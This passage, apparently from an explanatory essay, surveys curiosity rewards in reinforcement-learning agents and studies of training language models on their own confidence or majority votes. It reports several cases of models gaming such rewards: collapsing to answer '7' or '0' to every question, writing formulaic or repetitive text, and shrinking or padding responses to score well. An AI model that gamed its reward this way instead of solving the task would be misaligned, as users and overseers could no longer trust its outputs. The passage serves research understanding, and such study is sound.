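The agent rewarded for prediction error did worse than the agent with no curiosity. Burda and colleagues saw it going back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's last move at random, so at the boundary the agent couldn't predict whether one more step would take it across. Its prediction was often badly wrong, and practice couldn't improve it.

Researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*, after a thought experiment in which an agent finds a television showing static. Suppose there is one in the post robot's lobby. The robot's error in predicting an unfamiliar corridor halves with every visit, while its error in predicting the static stays at 1:

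| Visit | Prediction error, corridor | Prediction error, television | Learning progress, corridor | Learning progress, television |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.063 | 0 |

If the robot is rewarded for prediction error, it can earn at most 2 points in total from the corridor, but it earns a point every time it looks at the television. If it is rewarded for learning progress instead, it earns nothing from the television. It still earns something from the corridor until it has learned it, and then it has a reason to move on.

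RND avoids part of the trap because its second network only has to recognise the current screen, not predict the next one. A coin toss therefore becomes familiar once the agent has seen both sides. But static never repeats exactly, so RND can keep scoring it as new.

Hou and colleagues tested learning progress in a simulation where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 regions and counted how many each agent visited. In a noisy version, the agent had an extra action that froze the car and returned random numbers instead of an observation.

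| Reward | Regions visited without noise (%) | Regions visited with noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Disagreement between several models | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| Prediction error for features the agent controls | 90.9 | 12.8 |
| RND | 45.5 | 28.0 |

Noise reduced exploration least when the agent was rewarded for learning progress. Its lead over model disagreement in the noisy version is small, given how much the five runs varied, and without noise it led to less exploration than several other rewards. The reward in the third row was meant to resist noise by ignoring whatever the agent can't influence. It probably failed because the agent's own action switched the noise on. The signal did depend on the agent's action, so checking only for that dependence couldn't protect the agent from the noise.

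On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent rewarded for learning progress started scoring within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million. Hou and colleagues also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, their reward is zero exactly when the model has learned nothing.

### When curiosity misses the most informative choice

Agents can be distracted by more than noise. Viteri and colleagues imagine a machine with an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. When the agent starts the machine, it must permanently choose one of two modes, inspection or play. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring. Play gives the agent a display whose digits it controls and whose colours change at random. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes, so inspection gives it everything it could learn from play and also reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, which play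 can't do by any fixed time.

They prove that an agent with a reward for surprising observations always chooses play if it discounts future rewards, because the colours stay unpredictable. An agent with a reward for empowerment also chooses play, because it keeps control of the digits. An agent with their count-based novelty reward chooses play if it adds up its rewards over 64 steps or more. An agent with a reward for gaining information chooses inspection if it discounts future rewards.

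The way an agent measures learning also affects which option it prefers. In another of their examples, there are four unknown yes-or-no facts, so there are 16 possible combinations, all equally likely at first. One option reveals all four facts at once, while the other reveals three of them, one at a time, and never the fourth. If the reward is the total change in the probabilities that the agent assigns to the 16 combinations, learning all four facts at once earns 15/16 + 15 × 1/16 = 1.875. Learning a single fact earns 1, so learning three in a row earns 3, and the agent prefers the option that teaches it less. If the reward is the information gained, the first option earns 4 bits and the second earns 3, so the agent prefers to learn all four facts.

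These proofs assume that the agent finds the best policy for its reward. A real agent might do better or worse, depending on what it learns first.

### The best results so far

Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, use novelty to guide exploration without training an agent to seek it. Their method has set a record on *Montezuma's Revenge* among methods with no built-in knowledge of the game. It runs many copies of the game at once, with short bursts of mostly random moves in each. When a copy loses a life, the method replaces it with a duplicate of the surviving copy that has the highest score or, if scores are tied, the highest RND error on its screen. Points are so rare that the choice often depends on RND error, and exploration failed without it.

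They then trained agents on the best games this search had found, so no person had to provide a demonstration. Like Salimans and Chen, they started training near the end of a game and worked backwards.

| Mean score | RND (2018) | Search guided by RND error, then training (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 8,152 | 196,312 |
| *Pitfall!* | −3 | 101,972 |
| *Venture* | 1,859 | 6,436 |

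The best curiosity-trained agent in the comparison scored about 14,500 on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Much of the advantage comes from being able to save and reload the game. The post robot can't return to an earlier junction with the battery charge it had then, or send out 30 copies of itself and keep only the luckiest run.

Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, describe an agent called Wayfarer that learns from a single running game without reloading it. It learns features of the screen that change slowly, such as which part of a level it is in, and practises skills that raise or lower each feature. The internal reward for a skill is

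r = u(x′) − u(x)

where u is the feature's value, x is the earlier screen and x′ the later one. Going out and back earns nothing overall, because the rewards cancel.

A countdown timer also changes slowly, so a skill could earn reward from it while the agent did nothing useful. To prevent this, Lintunen and Machado also train the features to help identify which action the agent took. This training strengthens the link from action to signal, and the agent performed worse overall without it.

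Wayfarer averaged 4,187 on *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with 1,829 for DreamerV3, a leading agent that learns partly from imagined experience. RND scored higher in 2018 but trained on about ten times as many frames, from 128 games running in parallel. In the detective game *Private Eye*, Wayfarer learned a skill that could reach a gun about 600 correct moves away. In *Pitfall!*, its skills could cross a deadly puddle and leap over holes, but no agent in the comparison, including Wayfarer, averaged above zero, which shows that moving around a world isn't enough if the agent doesn't find what is valuable in it.

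Agents are harder to guide in larger games. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) notes that curiosity can entirely replace external reward in simpler settings such as Atari games, but isn't enough on its own to complete Game Boy games. Its curious agents often learned a single route to one highly novel event, such as entering a new map, so the researchers ran the exploration repeatedly to collect a wider range of behaviour.

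### Learned from experience or built in?

Animals explore too. Singh and colleagues think evolution made exploring rewarding in itself because it was beneficial on average, even if animals found nothing on most trips. Hull's drive-reduction theory implies instead that each animal learns to value exploring because it has led to food or safety.

Newborns explore almost at once, which is evidence against the view that exploring is learned. A defender of that view could reply that they have already been fed a few times. But a newborn gets milk whether or not it has been looking around, so exploring probably has almost no effect on whether it is fed.

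Singh and colleagues also recall that rats will cross an electrified grid to explore an unfamiliar space. This shows that the reward is strong, but not whether it is innate, since a learned reward could be strong too. The behavior is still awkward to explain as learned, because one would have to find something in the rats' past that made new spaces worth a shock.

Monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window, though looking doesn't get them food. If they had learned to value looking because it once led to food, each look without food should weaken that value. Under the temporal-difference rule with a step size of 0.1, a learned value of 10 would fall to about 0.05 after 50 looks without food. Exploring keeps its appeal anyway, which is the strongest evidence that curiosity is built in, because a learned value should have faded.

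Barto reports that in 1959 the psychologist Robert White objected to saving drive reduction by adding a built-in need for exploration to hunger and thirst. White argued that exploring doesn't relieve any shortage in the body and has no clear end point like a finished meal. An exploring animal also seeks out more novelty, whereas a hungry one acts to reduce its hunger.

The evidence therefore favours a built-in reward, and the simulated searches for good reward functions show how one could evolve. Learning can still add other rewards, since a sound that regularly comes before something new could become rewarding through secondary reinforcement, as a sound that comes before food does.

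It is less clear which signal animals evolved. In a 1957 experiment that Barto describes, rats ran around a figure-of-eight track. One loop had horizontal stripes, which look much the same to a running rat, and the other had vertical stripes, which appear to keep changing. Many rats that first preferred the horizontal stripes later switched to preferring the vertical ones, but rats rarely switched the other way. A preference for the less familiar loop would have produced switches in both directions. The experimenters concluded that animals prefer things slightly more complex than they are used to, which is closer to a reward for learning progress than to one for novelty.

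Experiments suggest that novelty guides people's exploration. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, people who hoped to find a better reward kept returning to a random part of the environment. If learning progress drives exploration, people should instead turn away from things that offer nothing to learn, as *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* explains. The attraction to the random part weakened when there was no better reward to find, but it didn't disappear. Novelty-seeking explained people's choices better than seeking information or surprise.

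*Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans* reports that a bonus for novelty was associated with activity in the ventral striatum, a region also involved in processing reward. *Novelty is not surprise* found that novelty best explained how people searched for a hidden reward. It adds that the task may matter, since people asked to draw the most accurate map of the same environment might do better to seek out whatever they are least sure about.

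## Can a language model learn from its own confidence?

A curious agent seeks out what it can't yet predict. Researchers have also trained language models with roughly the opposite reward, one that rises as a model becomes more confident in its own answers. The main advantage is that this reward can be computed for any question without an answer key. Training a model on maths problems usually requires someone to supply correct answers to check the model's against, which gets harder as the problems approach the limits of what experts can solve.

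Confidence is an internal reward signal because nobody outside the model judges the response. Training can easily make a model more confident, but that leads to beneficial outcomes only where the model's confident answers are also correct.

### Five ways to score confidence

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step t it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and then picks one at random according to those probabilities, pₜ. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, list the main ways to turn this into a reward for a response of T tokens, y₁ to y_T:

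| Reward | Formula | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | (1/T) Σ KL(U ‖ pₜ) | Probabilities far from U, which treats all tokens as equally likely |
| Token-level entropy | −(1/T) Σ H(pₜ) | Little spread in the probabilities |
| Trajectory-level entropy | (1/T) Σ ln pₜ(yₜ) | Tokens that the model considers likely |
| Probability | p₁(y₁) × p₂(y₂) × … × p_T(y_T) | Likely tokens, and few of them |
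| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the most common among N responses, otherwise 0 | Agreement with the model's other responses |

The entropy H measures how spread out the probabilities are, and the KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If only two tokens are possible, a 50–50 split has an entropy of 0.69 and a divergence from U of 0. At 90–10, the entropy falls to 0.33 and the divergence rises to 0.51, so both rewards go up.

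A weakness of the fourth formula is that it favors short responses. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response scores 0.35 and a 100-token response scores 0.00003. The third formula gives both the same score because it averages over the tokens.

None of these numbers is the chance that an answer is right. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn against treating low entropy as a high chance of being right without further evidence. Voting is easier to justify. If a model gives the right answer 60 percent of the time, the majority of 101 responses will be right about 98 percent of the time. But if it gives the right answer 40 percent of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, the majority will be right only about 2 percent of the time.

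### A wrong answer at 60 percent

Take the second case and train the model on its majority answer. Training usually includes a penalty for change, equal to β times the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the old ones. The best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(r/β), where r is its reward, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the majority answer earns 1 and any other answer earns 0, the majority answer's probability goes from q to

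q′ = q × e^(1/β) / (q × e^(1/β) + 1 − q)

With β at 1, e^(1/β) is 2.72, so the wrong answer's probability rises from 0.6 to 1.63/(1.63 + 0.4), or about 0.80. A second step raises it to 0.92. The last column shows what would happen if a teacher marked the right answer instead.

| Steps | Wrong answer, majority rewarded | Right answer, majority rewarded | Right answer, teacher's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
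| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.93 |

The average reward equals the majority answer's share, so it climbs from 0.60 to 0.97 while accuracy drops from 40 percent to 3.

This calculation measures each change from the latest version of the model. If the penalty were always measured from the original model, the wrong answer would stop at 0.80. In practice that would help little, because β is usually tiny. At a common setting of 0.005, e^(1/β) is e²⁰⁰, so under the formula the wrong answer takes over almost completely in one step. He et al. found that adding a penalty of this size delayed their training's failure by only about 40 steps.

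They prove that in this process, often called *sharpening*, the majority answer's probability converges to 1 if that answer never changes and every update makes real progress. Near the end, an ideal step multiplies the total probability of the other answers by e^(−1/β), which is 0.37 in the example. Real updates make only part of this change, so convergence takes longer. In a check on four problems, each trained alone with 1,024 responses per step, the majority answers' share of responses rose from between 7 and 15 percent to between 98.5 and 99.8 percent after 50 steps. The majority answer never changed on any of the four problems.

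The first assumption is less likely to hold with fewer responses. If the model in the example gave only eight responses, the right answer would win the first vote about 29 percent of the time, counting ties as coin tosses. A little early luck could then push training in the other direction.

That seems uncommon. He and colleagues also trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, using trajectory-level entropy and eight responses per step. In 22 cases, the model only became more confident in its initial answer, whether right or wrong. Its answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

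### The first twenty steps

If sharpening mostly confirms what a model already believes, it is surprising that accuracy improves. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) investigated where the improvement comes from by training several small models on 7,500 maths problems. They used the first three rewards in the table, all of which they prove reduce entropy under simplifying assumptions. Accuracy usually rose for fewer than 20 steps, then declined and eventually fell below its starting level, but one model that already had extensive maths training kept improving.

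For one model with 3 billion parameters, they sorted its responses to about 500 test problems by whether the answer was right and whether it was in the required format:

| Responses | Before training | After 20 steps | After 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer in the right format | 260 | 288 | 261 |
| Right answer in the wrong format | 31 | 1 | 0 |
| All right answers | 291 | 289 | 261 |
| All responses in the wrong format | 67 | 3 | 2 |

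(The paper gives 235 right answers after 40 steps, but it seems to have swapped this total with the number of wrong ones.)

A marker that accepts only the right format would count 28 more responses as correct after 20 steps, even though the model was getting no more problems right than before. The model had learned to finish its responses and put the answer where the marker checks for it. This helps anyone who needs readable answers, but the gain can happen only once.

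Zhang and colleagues attribute the later decline in accuracy to the model using words such as "but", "wait" and "because" less often. A model is often unsure what comes next when it is about to change direction, so rewarding certainty discourages these words. In one model, their frequency fell from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 steps. They think training first makes a model less indecisive, then makes it reach conclusions too soon. The evidence is only correlational, and they did not test whether putting the words back would restore accuracy.

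Models that were already good at following instructions gained little. Zhang and colleagues tested this by blending the parameters of a base model, which has had only general training on text, with those of its instruction-tuned version. Blends with an initial entropy of 0.49 or more improved clearly, while those at 0.44 or less barely did. A high-entropy model has more bad tendencies for sharpening to remove. But in a study by He and colleagues, base models broke down sooner during training than versions that had learned from worked examples, despite having higher entropy.

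### Rise and collapse

Majority voting can keep improving a model for much longer. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used it to train a maths model with 7 billion parameters, taking 32 responses to each problem. On two of their three training sets, the model's accuracy on unseen competition problems roughly doubled, matching the peak accuracy of a model trained on correct answers.

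The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy again rose as fast as it did with training on correct answers, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three-quarters of the level that method eventually reached. It then fell steeply, just as the reward rose sharply. By that point the model was writing almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem.

A model that answers "7" to every question always agrees with itself, so it gets the highest possible reward. Further training with methods such as GRPO can't correct this, because a group of responses that all get the same reward provides no learning signal.

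He et al. tested whether better settings could prevent this. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on the same problems with each of the five rewards, tuning the settings separately for each. The rewards still failed, but in different ways. The probability reward produced ever shorter responses, as expected from its formula. Both entropy rewards led to repetition, because a model can predict a phrase easily once it has started repeating it. Performance declined most slowly with self-certainty and majority voting.

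Majority voting collapsed sooner when more responses were sampled per problem. With 32 responses it collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 within 220. With eight or fewer it lasted for a full pass through the data. A larger vote identifies the current majority more reliably, so it reinforces that majority faster. Using votes from an out-of-date version of the model was worse still and could ruin training within 20 steps. Even the most stable combination of settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes.

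They conclude that collapse is inevitable and that settings affect only when it happens. This goes beyond their evidence on self-certainty, which stayed stable in their tuning experiments with any number of responses, though it also brought little improvement.

Collapse can look different outside maths. According to *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026), confidence rewards push models towards formulaic writing. A story made of stock phrases scores well because each phrase is easy to predict.

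### Why small sets of problems are safer

The number of training problems strongly affected whether the model collapsed. He and colleagues trained the same model for 600 steps on sets of between 32 and 16,384 problems. It stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the smaller runs with different random seeds, the model never collapsed with 32 problems and always did with 512.

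Sharpening alone can't explain this. It drives each problem towards its own majority answer, not all problems towards the same one. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, traces the difference to the parameters that problems share. In a simplified model with two possible answers, the leaning towards one of them on problem i is

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

where uᵢ belongs to that problem alone, v is common to all of them, and λ is the strength of the common part. In a real network, v might be a habit of giving short answers or a liking for a certain number.

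Training changes uᵢ only when problem i comes up, but it changes v every time. At first the changes to v nearly cancel, because different problems lean different ways. But a small imbalance will grow as long as the problems are undecided. With votes of three responses, a problem is undecided while each answer has a probability between 21 and 79 percent. If the problems settle quickly, the imbalance stops growing while it is still harmless. With more problems, each one gets a smaller share of the training and takes longer to settle, so the imbalance has time to pull them all to one side.

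In a simulation with λ set to 0.1, where every problem started with 62 percent for one answer, the tipping point was about 536 problems. This is close to 512 only by coincidence, since Ding chose λ freely. Doubling λ cuts the tipping point to roughly a quarter. Problems that started above 79 percent never collapsed, however many there were.

Ding also tested the idea on a small neural network that had to identify which of two groups of three digits has the larger sum. The network never collapsed when its design ruled out any common push, but it did collapse when Ding added a common push back. Predictions based on the network's state before training were right in only 71 percent of cases, and most of the wrong ones underestimated the danger. The theory explains why small sets are safer, but it doesn't give a reliable limit for a real model.

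Small sets are useful when someone wants good answers to particular questions, because the model can practise on those questions without an answer key before answering them. When He and colleagues did this with 40 competition problems, accuracy rose and then levelled off. On another 30 problems, a model with 7 billion parameters averaged 68.1 percent accuracy after training, compared with 50.8 percent for a majority vote over 1,024 responses before training.

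The model could not have passed 50.8 if training had only made it more likely to give its initial majority answer to each problem, so practice on one problem must have changed the majority answer to another. He et al. saw this directly when they trained a model on single problems where its most confident response was usually wrong, and its answers to two problems it had not practised went from wrong to right. Still, a gain of 17 points on 30 problems is only about five problems, and Shafayat et al. found limited gains over majority voting when they tried the same kind of practice.

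"Safe" also has a narrow meaning here. In one run, He and colleagues picked 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. The model did not collapse, and its accuracy on two other tests improved, but after 100 steps its majority answer was wrong on all 32 problems.

### Collapse as a test of a model

When a model collapses can help a company choose which base model to train on correct answers, since trying them all is expensive. He et al. suggest first training each one on its own majority votes and noting when it collapses. They define the *Model Collapse Step* as the step at which fewer than 1 percent of the rewards match those the correct answer would have given.

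They tried this on seven models, with settings chosen to cause collapse quickly. The models ran for between 14 and 195 steps before collapsing, and those that lasted longer gained more from later training on correct answers. The collapse step predicted these gains better than a common measure of how often at least one of many responses is right. Finding it took about 1.2 billion tokens for all seven models, compared with 6.7 billion for full training.

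He and colleagues state that the test needs no correct answers, but their definition compares rewards with the correct ones. A tester without an answer key would need another sign of collapse, such as a sudden jump in agreement. The evidence also covers only seven models, several of them from the same families.

### Methods said to resist collapse

The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1 percent of the DAPO problems, with their correct answers, and found that accuracy on these peaked at about the same step as on other tests. This works, but it requires a few teacher's marks to find the peak.

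They also trained on the easiest third of DAPO, about 5,800 problems, which is far more than 512. In one version, they chose the problems where the model's answers agreed most often, which requires no answer key. Training stayed stable for three passes, and the results came close to those from training on the whole set with correct answers. This fits Ding's finding that the common pull affects problems less when the model is already confident about them.

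A third remedy is to collect the majority answers once, before training, and never update them. The model learned about as well as it did with fresh votes, and training was much more stable. With fixed labels, a model that answers "7" to everything earns a reward only on problems whose stored answer is 7. However, any labels that were wrong at the start are never corrected.

In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried two ways to keep updating the labels during training without using the model's majority answer to a problem as that problem's own label. In the first, a larger model rewords each problem, and the majority answer to each version serves as the label for the other. Training stayed stable on the easier MATH problems but still collapsed on about 14,000 problems from DAPO. A model that answers "7" to everything also answers "7" to the reworded problem, so it can still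 earn full reward without solving either version.

In the second version, the labels come from a *teacher*, here meaning a slowly changing average of the model's own past versions. After each step the teacher becomes

α × (old teacher) + (1 − α) × (current model)

with α rising from 0.99 towards 1. This version stayed stable on both sets of problems over runs of about 300 steps. These are its results for a model with 8 billion parameters trained on DAPO:

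| Accuracy (%) | Before training | Majority vote | Slow teacher | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 27.8 | 91.7 | 94.0 | 87.2 |
| MATH500 | 72.4 | 78.6 | 80.6 | 86.6 |
| AMC (competition) | 20.9 | 50.0 | 54.4 | 61.8 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition) | 3.8 | 11.3 | 16.4 | 24.6 |

The slow teacher beat majority voting on all four tests. Compared with training on correct answers, it did better on the easiest test but much worse on the other three. Much of the very large gain on GSM8K probably comes from format, since a model that can solve 72 percent of MATH500 should not get most school problems wrong.

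The method may be stable mainly because the teacher changes so little. If α follows the published schedule over 300 steps, the starting model still makes up a little under a quarter of the teacher at the end, and by then the teacher has almost stopped changing. The method is therefore close to using fixed labels. Some change does help, because accuracy on GSM8K was only 88.4 percent when the teacher never changed.

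In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) instead combine self-certainty with agreement, the share of responses that have the same final answer. They rescale each reward within its group of responses, so that neither dominates, and take the average. They combine the two because a model can exploit each in a different way. When rewarded only for agreement, a model with 1.5 billion parameters produced long, rambling responses that ended in a common answer. When it was rewarded only for self-certainty, its responses shrank from about 990 tokens to 100.

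| Reward | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Agreement only | Fell from 71.8% to 0% between steps 120 and 140 |
| Self-certainty only | 0% by the end of training |
| Both | Fell from 56.6% to 1.1% between steps 240 and 260 |
| Both, with a penalty on certain tokens | Still at 89% of its peak at step 340 |

Using two rewards therefore added about 120 steps over agreement alone. The penalty in the last row applies to the tokens that do most to reduce entropy. To find them, Joarder and colleagues multiply how much more likely a token is than average by how much more credit than average its response received. A token that is high on both is already likely, and the update will tend to make it more likely. The 2 percent of tokens with the highest products are penalized if their probabilities change much in one update.

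Larger models were more stable. One with 3 billion parameters kept at least 95 percent of its peak accuracy for 340 steps, and one with 7 billion showed no collapse in 240 steps.

The paper's title first called the method "collapse-free" and now calls it "collapse-resistant", which is more accurate. The penalty slows sharpening but doesn't change what the rewards favour, so a model that gives the same answer to everything with complete certainty would still get the maximum score on both rewards. Joarder and colleagues claim only that the method resists collapse, and they ran each experiment only once.

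Neither method has been tested for long enough to show whether it prevents collapse. At these batch sizes, runs of 300 and 340 steps amount to roughly 38,000 and 43,000 attempts at a problem, while the best-tuned runs by He and colleagues, which had no such protection, collapsed only after about 68,000. On present evidence, the two-reward method delays collapse. There is a stronger case that the slow teacher prevents it, because its labels barely change as the model changes, but a teacher that kept learning at a steady rate would eventually pick up the model's flaws too.

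Stopping a model from giving every input the same answer may not be enough. When Ding added a bonus for keeping the mix of answers balanced across problems, the small network no longer did this, but it began to sort the inputs by features unrelated to their sums, and its accuracy still fell to chance.

### Checking an answer instead of repeating it

He et al. see a solution in tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding it. Their example is Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Making 49 from 4, 6 and 25 takes some searching, but 25 + 4 × 6 = 49 is easy to check.

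They trained two small models on 4,000 of these puzzles. Each model proposed a solution and was then prompted to check whether it used the right numbers and reached the target. The model's verdict became the reward, a method called *self-verification*. Both models became much more accurate than with a reward for trajectory-level entropy.

Around step 200, the reward became less accurate because the models found wrong solutions that passed their own check. Its accuracy then recovered and settled above 50 percent, while the share of correct solutions continued to rise. Fifty percent is a low standard for a yes-or-no verdict, since random guessing would be right half the time.

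The checker's skill also mattered. A base model learned with only one of two versions of the checking prompt, while its instruction-tuned counterpart learned with both and went from solving just over 60 percent of puzzles to more than 80 percent.

He and colleagues class self-verification as an external reward, because arithmetic determines whether a solution is right. But in this experiment the model itself judged the solutions, so self-verification is an internal reward signal by the definitions used here. It differs from confidence because it involves checking the arithmetic. A model can become surer that 25 + 4 × 6 is 50 without being right, but if it works out the sum, it may notice that the answer is 49.

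That chance depends on having a checking procedure to carry out. A model can recalculate a sum or test a solution by substituting it into an equation, but it has no similar procedure for an essay or a piece of advice. A model that judges its own essay may overlook the same weaknesses it overlooked while writing, and Yang and colleagues list such shared mistakes among the main risks of rewards based on confidence or agreement.

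## When does an external mark teach better than an internal signal?

A teacher's mark can give a language model new information about which answer is right, which the model's own confidence can't do because it depends only on what the model has already learned. How much information the mark adds depends on whether the teacher supplies the correct answer or only marks the model's answer right or wrong.

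Suppose a question has 1,024 possible answers, and the learner thinks they are all equally likely. Being told the correct answer gives it 10 bits of information, because log₂ 1,024 is 10. If the learner guesses and hears only "right" or "wrong", it gains about 0.011 bits on average, because the verdict will almost certainly be "wrong", which leaves 1,023 answers.

| Learner's chance of being right | Information in the correct answer | Information in a pass or fail | Ratio |
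|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,024 | 10 bits | 0.011 bits | About 900 |
| 50% | 6.0 bits | 1.0 bit | 6 |
| 95% | 0.79 bits | 0.29 bits | 2.7 |

(The lower two rows assume that the learner divides its remaining doubt equally among the other answers.)

A pass-or-fail mark gives at most 1 bit of information, and only when the learner has an even chance of passing. On hard problems, where the learner most needs help, it gives almost no information. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculate that if an attempt succeeds with probability p, a model needs roughly 1/p attempts to estimate even one part of an update reliably. Their model initially solved one type of puzzle 0.1 percent of the time, so it would have needed about a thousand attempts.

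Some internal signals do provide new information. When the post robot's gauge rises at the charger, the robot learns something about the building. But the gauge, like a score, doesn't show the robot what else it could have done.

| | Supervised answer | External score | Internal reward signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information per trial | High: the right action, sometimes with the steps | At most 1 bit for a pass or fail | Varies: a gauge measures the world, confidence only the learner |
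| Cost | Someone must know the answer | Someone, or a program, must be able to judge the attempt | Almost nothing per trial once a designer or evolution has supplied it |
| Delay | None if the answer is ready | From instant to years | Usually none, though the benefit may come late |
| Typical error | A wrong answer in the key | A score for the wrong thing | A signal that rises without a benefit |
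| Ceiling | What the teacher knows | What the judge can recognise | What the signal tracks |

A judge can sometimes recognise a good answer without being able to find one, as with number puzzles that are easier to check than to solve. A learner can therefore surpass its teacher by learning from scores, even though each score gives it less information than an answer would.

### Eight problems, many attempts

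In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied how poor marks can get before a language model stops learning from them. They trained Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on maths, science and algorithmic puzzles. Normally, a program gave a reward of 1 if the model's final answer matched a stored one and 0 if it didn't. To weaken this supervision, they cut the number of problems, corrupted the stored answers, or replaced them with the model's own judgement.

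In the smallest experiment, the models practised on eight problems. The table shows how much they had improved by the time the training reward levelled off, defined here as reaching 99 percent of its maximum.

| Trained on eight maths problems | Reward levels off | Gain on MATH-500 (points) | Gain on AMC (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion parameters | Step 302 | 29.7 | 18.7 |
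| Llama 3.2 Instruct, 3 billion | Step 55 | 10.8 | 8.8 |

At step 302, a Qwen model training on 2,048 problems was about one point behind on average across these two tests. The extra 2,040 answers had not helped by then.

Eight problems still produced about 155,000 marks, because the model gave 512 responses at each of 302 steps. All of these marks depended on the same eight answers, which can't have taught the model much new maths. The marks more likely helped it find out which of its existing methods worked. Llama learned its eight problems much faster but improved less on others, and it needed at least 512 training problems to make meaningful progress on new ones.

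### When most of the answers are wrong

In the next experiment, Rahman and colleagues corrupted part of the answer key for 2,048 problems. They sampled 96 responses to each chosen problem and marked the most common wrong answer as correct. This is a harsher test than using random errors, because the model already tends to make these mistakes.

Most models did about as well when up to 30 percent of the answer key was corrupted as when it was clean. At 50 percent, Llama did worse in maths and science, and Qwen did worse in the puzzles. In maths and science, Qwen kept its gains with 70 percent of the answers wrong, and it still improved somewhat on new problems when almost all the answers in the key were wrong.

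A key that is 90 percent wrong may still help because it contains about 205 correct answers, far more than the eight that were enough before. The wrong answers may also do limited damage because they have little in common. Learning a method that solves one problem often helps with another, but learning to answer 12 to one question doesn't make a model more likely to answer 35 to the next. Rahman and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their results for Llama show that it can't hold for every model. Llama's training reward rose almost equally fast however many answers were wrong, apparently because the model was learning the stored answers one by one.

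Removing the answer key altogether did more damage. Training on 1,024 problems then rewarded the most common answer among 16 responses, and only the maths-trained Qwen model kept improving. Another Qwen model, with 3 billion parameters, improved in science for a while and then collapsed after about 500 steps. Other models trained on their own votes have also collapsed.

By step 846, the model was answering 0 to every question. In one problem, it correctly calculated how much sugar to dissolve in 100 grams of water to get a certain concentration, 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. In another, it derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answered 0. Both responses earned full reward. The model that collapsed in the experiment by Shafayat and colleagues wrote almost random text, but this one could still work through the problems. Its reward depended only on the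 last line, so checking even one answer against a stored key would have exposed the failure.

Self-certainty did even worse and collapsed in every setting, after about 200 steps with the maths-trained Qwen model. But He et al. found the same reward stable in their tuning experiments, so its stability seems to depend on the model and settings.

### Why one family learned and the other memorised

Rahman and colleagues had a language model group responses by their reasoning and found that Llama's were more varied than Qwen's. This suggests that trying too few approaches doesn't explain why Llama failed.

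They then asked OpenAI's o3 model whether the reasoning in each response supported its final answer, a property they call *faithfulness*. In maths, the reasoning supported far fewer of Llama's correct answers. A response might contain muddled algebra followed by the right number, which the model had memorised. Rewarding the right number also reinforces the muddled algebra. The evidence comes from only eight problems with 16 responses each, at selected points in training, though other judges mostly agreed with o3 on a small sample.

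To see whether they could repair the weakness, the researchers trained some copies of Llama's 3-billion-parameter base model on another 52 billion tokens of maths text. They then trained each version on about 43,500 solved problems, giving half of the versions the full reasoning and the others only the finished solution. Finally, they trained all of them with eight problems, with an answer key that was 70 percent wrong, or with majority votes.

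| Teaching before the weak marks | Eight problems | 70% wrong answers | Majority votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished solutions only | No clear gain | No clear gain | No clear gain |
| Full reasoning | Modest gain | No clear gain | Modest gain |
| Extra maths text and finished solutions | No clear gain | Modest gain | No clear gain |
| Extra maths text and full reasoning | Largest gain | Largest gain | Largest gain |

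Weak marks and internal signals therefore worked best after extensive, more informative teaching. It is less certain that faithfulness was the reason. Training on full reasoning made the responses more faithful, but it could also have taught the model to check its work or write longer solutions. Training on full reasoning also used about four times as many tokens as training on finished solutions, although both amounts were tiny compared with the extra maths text.

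### Rewards from a coin toss

If a mark teaches by carrying information, a mark with no information should teach nothing. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found an apparent exception. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started with 49.4 percent accuracy on MATH-500, using several rewards:

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
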